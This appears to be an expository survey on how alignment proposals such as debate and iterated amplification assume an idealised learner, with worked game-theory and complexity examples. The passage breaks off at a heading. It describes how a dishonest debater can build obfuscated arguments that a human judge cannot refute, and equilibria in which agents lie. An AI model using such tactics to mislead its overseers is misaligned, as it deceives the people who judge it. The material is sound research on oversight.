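# Ideal-learner assumptions in alignment proposals and what gradient descent delivers

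## What is an ideal learner, and what do alignment arguments use it for?

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend. Most AI systems get their behaviour from training, in which a developer runs a neural network on many examples or tasks, scores the results, and adjusts the network to improve the score. Several alignment proposals are mainly about what to score. In debate, two copies of a system argue before a human judge, and the copy that persuades the judge gets the reward. In iterated amplification, a system learns to imitate a person who can question an earlier version of the system. In an assistance game, a system gets reward for serving a human goal that it has to infer. Other schemes keep training the system while it is in use and rely on its accumulated losses staying within a limit.

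The arguments for these proposals each rest on two premises. The first is that training brings the system to a certain state, such as achieving the best possible score. The second is that any system in that state behaves as wanted. If both hold, we can know that the trained system behaves as wanted without inspecting its inner workings. An ideal learner is a learner that is assumed to reach the required state.

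Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, call an argument of this form an "asymptotic guarantee", meaning that high performance during training implies approximate alignment. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe in a given setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company, and it states the two premises as separate claims. The first is that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game. The second is that in any such equilibrium the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases. Two more claims are that, after training, the error rate stays below a somewhat higher bound ε and errors at that rate cannot add up to an unacceptable outcome.

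Buhl and colleagues give "incentives" argument as a synonym and credit it to Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's safety strategy. That document discusses evidence that a training process gives a system no incentive to pursue undesired instrumental goals, such as gaining power. Such evidence might not make a complete safety case, but it could reduce the reliance on other arguments, for instance that the system is unable to cause harm or that safeguards would contain it. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) uses "incentive arguments" differently, to mean arguments that a finished system expects to be caught often enough that misbehaviour is not worthwhile. An asymptotic guarantee instead concerns what training rewards.

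The division into two premises is older than the name. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) asked two questions of every proposal. Outer alignment is the question of whether we would like a model that was really trying to optimize the training objective. Inner alignment is the question of how training can guarantee such a model. These questions closely match the claims of Buhl and colleagues, but their first claim is only about how well a model plays, and a model could play perfectly during training without trying to optimize the training objective.

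In a later post, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, Hubinger tightened the definition of outer alignment to require that all models that perform optimally on the objective, in the limit of perfect training and infinite data, be aligned with human intent. Because the definition covers all such models, a single misaligned optimum makes the premise false, even if many others are aligned. The infinite-data condition addresses a difficulty that a reader of the post raised. On a finite set of examples, a model that has merely memorized the answers also scores perfectly, and its behaviour on any other question can't be inferred from that score.

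In learning theory, the standard framework for learning from finite data is Probably Approximately Correct (PAC) learning. It describes how many examples a learner needs to have a high probability of making few errors on new examples from the same source. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) extends it to "Aligned-PAC" learning, which replaces the single task with a family of imperfect proxies for the intended goal. Each proxy has its own loss, examples and threshold for acceptable performance, and the framework describes how many proxies the learner must see to do well on the rest. The guarantees still depend on assumptions about how the proxies the learner has seen relate to those it has not.

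### Gradient descent, policies and local optima

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. In most of the work discussed here, the network is a policy, a rule that maps what a system observes to what it does. For a language model, the observation is the text so far and the action is the next piece of text. The objective is the quantity that training is meant to improve, either a reward to raise or a loss to lower.

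Gradient descent is the usual way to improve it. For each weight, the gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes when that weight alone increases slightly. One step moves every weight a short distance in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − step size × gradient

The training program then recomputes the gradient at the new weights and repeats the step many times. Because the full data set is too large to process at every step, developers estimate the gradient from small random samples, a method called stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Reinforcement learning, which trains a policy on reward, commonly uses the same kind of step with an estimate of how expected reward changes with the weights.

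A toy network with one weight *w* shows how gradient descent can miss the lowest loss. Let its loss be 3*w*⁴ − 16*w*³ + 18*w*² + 27. This curve has one minimum at *w* = 0, where the loss is 27, and another at *w* = 3, where the loss is 0, with a peak between them at *w* = 1. The gradient is 12*w*(*w* − 1)(*w* − 3). If training starts at *w* = 0.5, the gradient is 7.5, so a step size of 0.01 moves *w* to 0.425, and further steps bring it to 0. If training starts at *w* = 1.5, the gradient is −13.5, so the first step moves *w* to 1.635, and further steps bring it to 3.

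The point *w* = 0 is a local optimum because no small change to the weight lowers the loss, but the loss is far lower at the global optimum, *w* = 3. Gradient descent stops making progress at either point, and because it uses only the slope at the current point, it cannot distinguish a run that has settled at *w* = 0 from one that has succeeded.

### What an argument can require training to reach

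The most demanding requirement is an exact optimum, where no available policy scores better. Hubinger describes an extreme version of one form of amplification, in which a model becomes a perfect predictor over all possible inputs. This requires infinite data, model size and training time.

When two learners train against each other, the best policy for each depends on the other's, so ideal learners must reach an equilibrium. This is the hoped-for outcome in debate. Game theory has several solution concepts, and a small table can show how they differ. The row player chooses Up or Down and the column player chooses Left or Right. Each cell gives the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

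| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

A dominant strategy is best whatever the other player does, so an argument that relies on one needs no assumption about the opponent. Up is dominant for the row player because it yields 2 instead of 1 against Left, and 4 instead of 3 against Right. The column player has no dominant strategy, since Left is the better reply to Up and Right is the better reply to Down.

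A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. Here the only one is Up and Left, with payoffs 2 and 1. Down and Right would give both players more, so an equilibrium need not be the best outcome for anyone.

A Stackelberg equilibrium is the best outcome for a leader who commits first, given that the follower responds as well as possible. If the leader, here the row player, commits to Down, the follower answers Right and the leader earns 3. This is more than the 2 the leader earns in the Nash equilibrium, even though Down is the dominated move. *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (Conitzer, 2017) stresses that the commitment has to be absolute. A leader who could still switch after seeing Right would switch to Up, and the follower would foresee it.

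The leader can do better still by committing to a mixed strategy, meaning a probability for each move. Suppose the leader commits to Up with probability 2/3. Left and Right are then each worth 2/3 to the follower, but the leader earns about 3.67 if the follower picks Right and only 1.67 if the follower picks Left. Theorists therefore distinguish a strong version, where the follower breaks ties in the leader's favour, from a weak version, where the follower breaks them against the leader. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) cites an earlier result that for almost all payoff tables the leader can attain the same value under both. In this table, the leader can avoid the tie by lowering the probability of Up slightly, which makes the follower prefer Right. At a probability of 0.6, Right is better than Left by 0.2, and the leader earns 3.6, only 0.07 less than before, from any follower who settles on a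 single reply with a payoff less than 0.2 below the best.

Moving first can also hurt a player. In matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and the row player wins 1 if the coins match and loses 1 if they differ. *Computing Optimal Commitments to Strategies and Outcome-Conditional Utility Transfers* (2024) uses it as an example in which a leader who must commit to one definite move always loses 1, while the simultaneous game is worth 0. The leader can remove this disadvantage by committing to a mixed strategy, which randomizes between moves. Matching pennies is a zero-sum game, meaning one player's gain is the other's equal loss. In every two-player zero-sum game, a leader who commits to the best mixed strategy has the same expected payoff as in a Nash equilibrium. This follows from the minimax theorem, which Roughgarden (2018) proves from linear programming in *Barbados Lectures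 on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*.

No training run that stops after finitely many steps can be guaranteed to reach an exact equilibrium, so the more careful arguments require only an approximate one. The equilibrium error α is the most that any player could still gain by changing strategy. Suppose in the first table the row player chooses Up nine times in ten and the column player always chooses Left. The row player earns 1.9 on average and could earn 2, while the column player cannot improve, so α is 0.1.

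This number measures lost reward, not wrong behaviour. To turn a limit on lost reward into a limit on how often a policy departs from the wanted behaviour, we need to know the margin, which is the least reward the policy loses each time it departs. If Up is the wanted behaviour in the table, the margin is 1, because Down earns the row player 1 less than Up in either column.

For neural networks there is a further gap between a local and a global equilibrium. Buhl and colleagues define equilibrium over model weights or policies, not over the moves in a single debate, so neither debater can raise its expected payoff across all debates by adopting a different policy. They split the claim that training reaches this equilibrium into three parts: an efficient pair of models in approximate global equilibrium exists, training has converged to a local equilibrium, and that local equilibrium is approximately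 global. Diminishing returns from further training are evidence for the second part. For the third, they offer what they call weak evidence, that equilibria of Stackelberg games small enough to write out as a table can be computed in time proportional to the table's size, but debate is not such a game. Roughgarden gives another reason for caution about such evidence, since an efficient algorithm, such as one that solves a linear program, need not resemble how players learn independently. Buhl and colleagues concede that SGD may stop at a local minimum and that they have no good evidence that it won't.

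### Low regret

Regret is how much worse a learner did over a period than the best alternative in a chosen set, called the comparison class. It is measured over the whole history of play, so it can be low even if the learner never settles on a fixed strategy. Here are five rounds of matching pennies, with H for heads and T for tails.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
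| Row player shows | H | T | H | T | T | |
| Column player shows | H | H | H | H | T | |
| Row player's payoff | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Payoff had row always shown H | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | +3 |

Suppose the comparison class contains two policies, "always heads" and "always tails". The better one would have earned the row player 3 instead of 1, so the row player's regret is 2, or 0.4 per round. The column player lost 1 in total and would have won 1 by always showing heads, so that player's regret is also 0.4 per round.

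What we can conclude from low regret depends on the comparison class. Had the class included every possible sequence of moves, the best alternative would have scored 5 and the row player's regret would have been 4. No learner can keep regret low against a class that large. In Roughgarden's example, an opponent flips a coin each round to decide which of two actions scores 1 and which scores 0. The best sequence in hindsight scores 1 per round, while any learner averages one half. If the class contains only bad policies, a learner can have zero regret just by matching the best of them.

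A learner can achieve low regret against fixed strategies, and in two-player zero-sum games low regret leads to equilibrium. If the players' average regrets are *a* and *b*, their time-averaged strategies form an equilibrium with error at most *a* + *b*. *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (2024) states the result in this form and credits it to Freund and Schapire (1999).

To prove this, let *v* be the row player's average payoff over the whole history. Let *M* be the most the row player could earn against the column player's average strategy, and let *m* be the least the row player could earn with their own average strategy. By the definition of regret, *a* = *M* − *v* and *b* = *v* − *m*, so *a* + *b* = *M* − *m*. If both players use their average strategies, the row player's payoff lies between *m* and *M*, so neither player can gain more than *M* − *m* by switching.

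In the five rounds above, the row player showed heads 40 per cent of the time and the column player 80 per cent. If both players use those mixtures, the row player's expected payoff is −0.12. Always showing heads would raise it to 0.6, a gain of 0.72. The column player could gain 0.08 by switching. The two gains add up to exactly 0.8, which is the bound, so the larger gain is within it.

Two restrictions on this link matter for alignment. First, it holds for zero-sum games. In other games, low regret against fixed strategies leads only to a weaker solution, the coarse correlated equilibrium, as Chen, Chen and colleagues explain in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate* (2023). Second, it holds for the average over the history, whereas a developer deploys the last iterate, the network at the end of training. *Fast and Furious Symmetric Learning in Zero-Sum Games* (2025), which analyses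 gradient descent as a learner in such games, also states convergence for time-averaged strategies, and the last iterate of a gradient method may keep cycling.

The number of possible actions is a further obstacle. The standard low-regret method, exponential weights, keeps a weight for each action and raises or lowers it according to how well the action would have done. According to Roughgarden, bringing average regret down to ε takes a number of rounds proportional to log *n*/ε², where *n* is the number of actions. The number of rounds therefore grows slowly with *n*, but each round requires an update for every action. In a debate, the actions are passages of text. Chen and colleagues, who formalize optimal play in debate as low regret, put the number of actions at 2 to the power of the response length, and that length may be in the hundreds or thousands.

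They get around this with an oracle, a subroutine that returns the best reply to everything the opponent has done so far. An oracle that finds the best reply after random noise has been added to the payoffs is enough for an efficient low-regret method, though an exact oracle in general is not. Their analysis counts each oracle call as one unit of time, and their debate experiments use language models in place of the oracle. The argument therefore still relies on an ideal learner, because the theorem covers how to combine best replies but assumes that something can find them.

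The least demanding state is a point where the gradient is zero. Every optimum in the interior of the weight space is such a point, but so are many other points. The toy loss has three, at *w* = 3 (loss 0), *w* = 0 (loss 27) and the top of the hump at *w* = 1 (loss 32). In a game, the corresponding condition is that a very small change to either player's own weights does not change that player's payoff to first order. An argument whose second premise held at every such point would require very little of training, but it would have to show that even the worst of these points is safe.

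### Why researchers idealize the learner

The simplest reason to use an ideal learner in an alignment argument is that nobody can yet prove what training will find. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses language models that improve by training on their own judgements and proves, for a linear model, that the influence of a poor starting model decays exponentially. It describes proving stable convergence for full Transformers, the network design behind current language models, as a major open problem. Shah and colleagues argue more generally that the science of deep learning cannot yet provide theoretical guarantees, and that it is unclear whether a mathematical theory could ever cover open-ended deployment.

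By contrast, researchers can study the objective now. Whether honesty is the best strategy in a given debate game depends on the game's rules, so researchers can use complexity theory to study the question before any system can play the game well. Shah and colleagues give this as one of their reasons for concentrating on debate. A negative result is also useful. If the best available strategy includes lying, better training makes the system worse, and a designer would want to know that before paying for the training run.

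Idealization cannot make the first premise true, and researchers differ on how much that should count against it. An alternative is to accept a flawed training signal and work on how networks generalize from it. Shah and colleagues say they are more hopeful about improving the signal through debate than about understanding and controlling generalization well enough to rely on it. Buhl and colleagues, who work within the same approach, do not think their sketch can support a strong alignment argument today.

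## What does AI safety via debate assume about its debaters?

Much of the theory of debate concerns the second premise of an asymptotic guarantee: if the debaters play well enough, the answers they give are right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, introduced the game and proved the first result of this kind. They had in mind tasks where a person cannot judge an answer even with an explanation, because its flaws are too subtle to notice. A second AI system that earns reward for exposing flaws could point them out, and the first system could defend its answer. The simplest version of the game has four steps:

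1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and declares a winner, on the basis of which debater said the most true and useful things.

The game is zero-sum, and training uses self-play, in which a network plays against a copy of itself. After training, the developer can stop the game at step 2 and use the answer without holding a debate.

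Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no further objection, Bali wins. The full case for Bali would be a tree of every point and counterpoint about every destination, far too large for a judge to read. The debate follows a single path through that tree, and the path is good evidence about the whole tree only if both debaters pick the best statement available at each turn. If Bob had not known about the expedited service, Alaska would have won for a bad reason.

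### What optimal play can achieve

To find out how much a judge could learn from perfect debaters, Irving and colleagues put no limit on the debaters' computing power and replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm. The number of steps such an algorithm takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, which is computer scientists' usual rough standard for a feasible computation.

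Without debate, the judge can decide only the problems in P, which polynomial-time algorithms solve. If Alice may make one statement, the judge can decide the problems in NP, where a "yes" answer has a proof that is easy to check. If Bob may then reply, Alice wins when there is a statement *x* such that, for every reply *y*, the judge sides with Alice. Each further turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to this condition. When the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a program can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it takes exponentially many steps. One example is perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of turns.

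By the theorem, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play gives the right answer after polynomially many statements. The proof uses the textbook result that every such problem is equivalent to an alternating condition like the one above. Alice makes the "there is" choices and Bob makes the "for every" choices.

A program that uses little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps illustrates the idea behind the textbook result. Nobody could read a record of the whole run, but the contents of the memory at any one moment are short enough to write down. Alice claims that the program ends in a certain state, and supports this by stating what the memory held at the halfway point. If her claim about the end is false, at least one of the two halves contains an error. Bob picks a half to dispute, Alice states the midpoint of that half, and they repeat this until, after 100 rounds,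 they are disputing a single step, which the judge can check. Alice wins whatever Bob picks if she has told the truth throughout, but if she has lied, she loses to a Bob who picks a half with an error every time.

Irving and colleagues apply the same method to counting primes. Suppose Alice is asked how many primes are below 16 and says seven. The right answer is six (2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13). Alice has to divide her total between the two halves of the range, and claims four primes below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the count for the upper half, which has only two primes. Alice then claims two primes from 8 to 11, then one from 8 to 9, and finally that 9 is prime. The judge has to check a few additions and whether 9 is prime.

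Bob could find the false half each time only by counting the primes in it. This is easy below 16, but for *n*-bit numbers the fastest exact method Irving and colleagues cite takes about 2^(*n*/2) steps, so the debaters' work doubles with every two extra bits while the judge's stays small. Irving and colleagues call their complexity results "analogies only" and do not expect practical machine learning to solve all of PSPACE. They take the results to show that, in principle, debate is limited by the models and our ability to train them rather than by the judge.

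### The separate hope about gradient descent

The theorem describes optimal play but does not cover how a network might learn it. Irving and colleagues begin with the empirical claim that in the debate game it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They hope that, if this is true, both debaters try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They also hope that "some version of gradient descent", such as the self-play that trained AlphaZero to play Go, can find approximate Nash equilibria.

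Training also has to be stable around these equilibria. Irving and colleagues describe how debaters could otherwise learn to be honest, forget how to defend against dishonesty, and then lose to an opponent that happens to drift into lying. They hope for stability because self-play had produced impressive results in Go, chess, shogi and the video game Dota 2. Fixed rules decide who wins those games, whereas debate relies on a human judge.

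Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) soon restated the hope as a requirement in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They wrote that a debating agent becomes aligned only if training makes it converge to a Nash equilibrium in which both copies try to help the user. They also reported a "dire lack" of theoretical guarantees for the popular network designs and training methods.

Leike and colleagues require a particular equilibrium, while Irving and colleagues hoped that every equilibrium would be honest. The difference matters because a game can have several equilibria. Kovařík and Carey (2019) point out in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that all Nash equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game have the same expected payoff. They can still contain different answers. If a judge is as likely to side with a particular false answer as with a true one, regardless of which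 debater defends it, then defending the false answer can also be an equilibrium. Kovařík and Carey therefore assess a debate design by how often optimal play leads the judge into error.

According to Hubinger, debate is outer aligned if honest and helpful advice is the strategy most likely to win, because in the limit of training the first debater will defend whichever position has the best chance. Hubinger calls it a "very open question" whether honesty has this advantage. Some positions may be harder to defend regardless of whether they are true, for instance because the argument for them has more parts. When discussing how capable debate could make a system, Hubinger also concedes that no model is arbitrarily strong, even in the limit of training.

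### Obfuscated arguments

That concession also matters for honesty. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano reported on debates between people about physics questions and found that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that nobody can find. They call this the obfuscated arguments problem and illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes.

Suppose two debaters disagree about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does, and offers a fast test that shows a number is composite without finding its factors, along with a proof that the test works. The dishonest debater says that it does not, and supports this with two sub-claims, that there is no prime factor below some number *X* and that there is none above *X*. Both debaters can run the test, so both know that at least one sub-claim is false.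 To say which one, the honest debater would have to know where a factor lies. Someone who could always tell which half of a range contains the smaller factor could find it in about a thousand halvings, but nobody knows a feasible way to factor a number this large.

The honest debater can therefore only reply that there is a mistake somewhere, and the dishonest debater can say the same about the proof of the test. If the judge checks steps at random, the honest argument always passes and the dishonest one almost always does.

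Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat debate in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that flaws in a primality proof are easier to find than factors. The physics arguments worried them more, since for every question they were studying they could build an obfuscated argument that was hard to distinguish from a valid one. To build one, the debater starts with a false answer and chooses a related sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, but has about an even chance of being true anyway. The debater then argues that the sub-claim supports the answer. After many repetitions, the debater can usually defend the answer from several false assumptions, without knowing which ones are false.

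The PSPACE theorem still holds, but only for debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor the number. Barnes and Christiano's later extension to NEXP, a larger class that covers proofs of exponential length, has the same limitation. They conclude that if debaters are limited to polynomial time, a judge can trust only conclusions in the class MA, whose proofs can be verified by a polynomial-time check that may use random choices. They had hoped that debaters would use their own compact concepts to navigate arguments too long to write out. But an expert's reasons for knowing an answer may not help them find a flaw in a long argument made for a layperson.

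Barnes and Christiano describe two cases in which a judge could still trust an argument, and later protocols use both. The argument might be small enough that random checking would find a single flaw, or robust enough to be right unless it contains many flaws.

### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) restricts debate to arguments that the debaters can write out in full. It requires that the honest debater need only polynomial time, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. It treats human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without revealing how, and the judge may consult it only a few times.

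In the simplest version, all parties agree on a procedure for answering the question, and some of its steps call for human judgement. The debate then has three steps:

1. Alice writes out every step of the procedure.
2. Bob names one step as wrong.
3. The judge reads only that step and the earlier material it depends on. Alice wins if the step is right, and Bob wins if it is wrong.

If Alice's answer is right, she can win with a complete and correct record, whatever Bob says. If it is wrong, the record must contain a wrong step. Because the record shows every step, Alice cannot obscure the error, and Bob can find it by running the procedure himself and comparing his steps with hers.

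A second version allows for human judgements that vary between people. At each step Alice states a probability, for example that 75 per cent of raters would find a clear flaw in a certain study. The debaters then jointly draw a random number, which neither can control, to decide which outcome the procedure continues with. Bob can stop the debate at any step. If he does, human raters answer the question at that step, and Alice wins if their verdicts are close enough to her stated probability. If he never does, the judge accepts Alice's result.

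In this version, the honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate raises the odds. The result requires small shifts in human judgement to have a limited effect. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer must change by less than *K*δ for some constant *K*. The number of human judgements grows with *K*² and does not depend on the length of the procedure, but with the published protocol's constants it is about 20 million even when *K* is 1. Brown-Cohen and colleagues were establishing how this number grows, and a practical version would need far smaller constants.

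These guarantees hold for every question, and the honest debater's strategy works against any opponent. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue that this justifies self-play, since the side with the right answer can always get the larger expected payoff. But the honest strategy requires a debater that can very accurately predict human judgement on any question, and they acknowledge that this may overestimate AI systems. Unlike Irving and colleagues, they also keep running the debate after training, and trust Alice's output only if Bob points out no flaw.

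Restricting debaters to written-out arguments is a serious limitation, because an AI system may reach a conclusion by a short route that only another AI system could follow. According to *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, the version that a person could check may be too long for the system to produce. Debate therefore needs protocols that explore only part of the argument, but the natural designs for those have the same problem with obfuscation.

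### Stable arguments

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, return to debates that break a claim into sub-claims, but change who has to find the error. In earlier protocols, Bob loses if he cannot locate the flaw in Alice's argument. Here Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to Alice's sub-claims, and Alice, the prover, has to show where those probabilities are wrong. The debate proceeds as follows:

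1. Alice answers the question yes or no, and Bob states a probability that the answer is yes. The protocol makes a random draw with that probability, and Alice earns a small reward if the result matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's latest probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks the current claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob states how likely each combination of true and false sub-claims is.
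4. The protocol draws one combination from Bob's probabilities and works out whether it makes the current claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a sub-claim, and the debate returns to step 2 with that sub-claim as the current claim.
6. In the last round, human judgement takes the place of Bob's probabilities.

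Suppose Alice breaks a false claim into ten sub-claims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. Bob can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, which gives each a 90 per cent chance of being true. These probabilities are consistent with the original claim being false. Alice has to choose blindly, so her pick will be true nine times in ten, and on average she gains nothing by calling Bob's figure too high or too low.

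The same tactic can hurt an honest Alice. Suppose a true claim depends on 100 sub-claims that are all true. A dishonest Bob can call the claim false by saying that exactly one sub-claim is wrong, and still give each one a 99 per cent chance of being true. Each figure is then only one percentage point off, so Alice has little to gain by attacking any of them. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only sufficiently stable arguments.

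Stability, written ρ, limits how much small errors in an argument's sub-claims can affect its conclusion. If each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most δ, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρδ, even if the errors occur together in the most damaging way. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective. If 60 of 90 studies do, at least 15 of those 60 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, leaving a tie at 45. The most damaging pattern of errors picks those 15 at random. Each supporting study then has a 1 in 4 chance of being wrong, while the conclusion is certain to be wrong, so ρ is 4. By contrast, if a claim requires all of 100 sub-claims to be true, one error placed at random gives each sub-claim a 1 in 100 chance of being wrong and still overturns the conclusion, so ρ is 100.

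The protocol's rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round. With ρ = 4 and a depth of 3, the opening reward is at most 1/256, and the later ones are at most 1/64, 1/16, 1/4 and 1. If Bob starts with a false probability, he must eventually either contradict himself or face the human judgement. Because the rewards grow, Alice's gain at that point outweighs her earlier losses.

The protocol gives Alice and Bob different guarantees. An honest Alice has a positive expected payoff against any Bob, however powerful, if she can answer every sub-claim correctly and her argument is stable. If Alice is dishonest, some Bob can hold down her average payoff using only moderately more computation than she does, whether or not her argument is stable. The protocol therefore tends to reject true claims that have only unstable arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.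 The bound on Bob's computation includes a factor of 2^(3*q*), where *q* is the number of sub-claims per round. With ten sub-claims, this factor is about a billion, so the result is useful only when each claim has few sub-claims.

The strategy Bob needs to defeat a dishonest Alice depends on her strategy, so the solution concept is a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as leader. Alice answers all but a small fraction of questions correctly in any such equilibrium that is exact to within a tolerance that shrinks with depth. This holds on average over a distribution of questions, so she may still be wrong about a particular one. Bob must have a nearly best reply to every strategy Alice could adopt, which is a demanding requirement.

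The proof that a suitable Bob exists uses gradient descent on Bob's probabilities rather than a network's weights. It starts with a Bob who gives uniform probabilities, finds a way Alice could tell them from the truth, adjusts them, and repeats. It needs few adjustments, so the resulting Bob needs little computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that nobody could carry out this procedure, because each step requires the true answers. The theorem therefore shows that a good Bob exists, but training still has to find him. They recommend training the debaters with standard methods that converge to Stackelberg equilibria, which again assumes an ideal learner.

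The current version of the theorem, from July 2026, corrects an error in the 2025 preprint. The preprint defined stability with conditional probabilities (the probability of one sub-claim given others), while the current version uses the probability of each sub-claim by itself.

### Choosing sub-claims at random

Four of the same researchers have since found a simpler protocol for the same stable arguments. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, noticed that ρ is equivalent to a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, which theorists already used to study how many pieces of information an algorithm must read. Calculating it also gives Bob a rule for choosing what to check. After Alice has answered the question, each round has these steps:

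1. Alice breaks the current claim into sub-claims and says whether each is true. Her answers must together imply her answer to the current claim, or she loses.
2. Bob calculates the sensitivity of this argument. If it is above an agreed limit ρ, Alice loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and it becomes the current claim.

After *d* rounds, a human judge checks the remaining claim. Alice wins if her answer to it is right.

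Bob calculates the sensitivity by giving each sub-claim a weight. He makes the total weight as small as possible, while ensuring that every set of sub-claims whose reversal would overturn the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. The smallest possible total is the sensitivity, and Bob picks each sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. In the drug example, any set that overturns the majority includes at least 15 of the 60 supporting studies. Bob can therefore give each of the 60 a weight of 1/15, for a total of 4, and pick one of them with equal probability. If Alice is lying about the conclusion, at least 15 of the 60 must be wrong, so Bob picks a wrong one at least a quarter of the time.

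Bob never has to know which sub-claim is false, so Alice gains nothing by obfuscating. But he has to be lucky in every round, so a single run catches a lie about the original question with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ, which is 1 in 64 for ρ = 4 and *d* = 3. About 290 runs would raise the chance to 99 per cent, which is still far less work than checking all 729,000 claims at the bottom of a tree with 90 branches at each of three levels.

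An honest Alice always wins if she can produce a stable argument and correctly answer every sub-claim in it. Both results hold for every question, not only on average. Li and colleagues also prove that, if human judgement is a black box and each claim at the bottom of the tree gives the judge a different question, any protocol needs a number of human judgements proportional to ρᵈ. Even with perfect debaters, a cleverer debate game of this kind could not handle unstable arguments with only a few human judgements.

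*How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) instead removes the opponent and has a single system prove its answers to the judge, so two learners don't need to reach an equilibrium. The method works if the computation tolerates errors in a small fraction of the human judgements, or if the judgements have a certain algebraic structure. Li and colleagues describe the first condition as a special case of low sensitivity.

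### Are dominant strategies easier to learn?

Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters in their protocol, and consider this an important advantage over prover-estimator debate. They write that training towards dominant strategies is "much more stable and tractable" in practice than training towards Stackelberg equilibria, but they cite no study and report no experiment to support this.

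One plausible reason to agree with them is that a dominant strategy gives each debater a fixed target, whereas in a Stackelberg equilibrium Bob's best reply changes whenever Alice's strategy does. But a fixed target can still be hard to reach. A network can get stuck at a local optimum even without an opponent, and the training signal here may be weak. In the example with a 1 in 64 chance of detection, a lying Alice could win up to 63 runs in 64, while an honest one wins all 64.

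Calling Bob's random choice "dominant" is also a slight overstatement. In a single run, if Bob happened to know where the flaw was, he would do better to go straight to it. Random choice is close to optimal only after enough repetitions to make detection almost certain. The comparison with Stackelberg equilibria therefore remains a reasonable conjecture.

Some recent work still assumes that the debaters reach equilibrium. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) studies superintelligent agents that commit to answers one after another and then present evidence to a person. The paper assumes that they play a subgame perfect equilibrium, in which their strategies form a Nash equilibrium from every point in the game onwards. Sornwanee argues in a footnote that this kind of rationality is not complex, so superintelligent agents probably can and will behave that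 way.

Sornwanee's results show how much can depend on this assumption. In one case there are two possible answers, the true one is slightly easier to support, and each agent mainly wants the person to choose its answer but slightly prefers the person to be wrong. With an even number of agents, all give the right answer, and with an odd number, all give the wrong one. If there are two agents, a tie goes to the true answer, so the second agent would defeat a first agent that lied. If there are three, the majority wins, and the first agent can lie because it expects at least one of the others to join it. The theorem covers only agents that always predict correctly what all the later ones will do.

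*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), from the same month, takes the opposite approach and argues that research on supervising capable AI systems should centre on learning. A complexity-class result can guarantee that a debater with the right answer has a winning strategy, but the debater still has to learn that strategy.

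## What does iterated amplification assume about each round of training?

Iterated amplification needs only one learner that imitates well, whereas debate needs two learners to reach an equilibrium with each other. But that one learner has to imitate well many times in a row, because the model from each round becomes the assistant in the next.

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, proposed the method for tasks that no person could do or judge alone, such as comparing two designs for a city's transit system. Each round has four steps:

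1. A person receives a question and splits it into sub-questions, such as what each design would cost and which groups of passengers it would serve badly.
2. Copies of the current model answer the sub-questions.
3. The person combines these into an answer to the original question.
4. The developer trains the model to give that answer directly, without the sub-questions.

The first three steps are amplification, and the fourth is distillation. At first the model answers at random, so it can only learn answers that the person can give unaided. Once it has learned those, the person can use it to answer slightly harder questions. The person and the copies together have to outperform a single copy, but they don't have to work together efficiently.

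### The ideal limit

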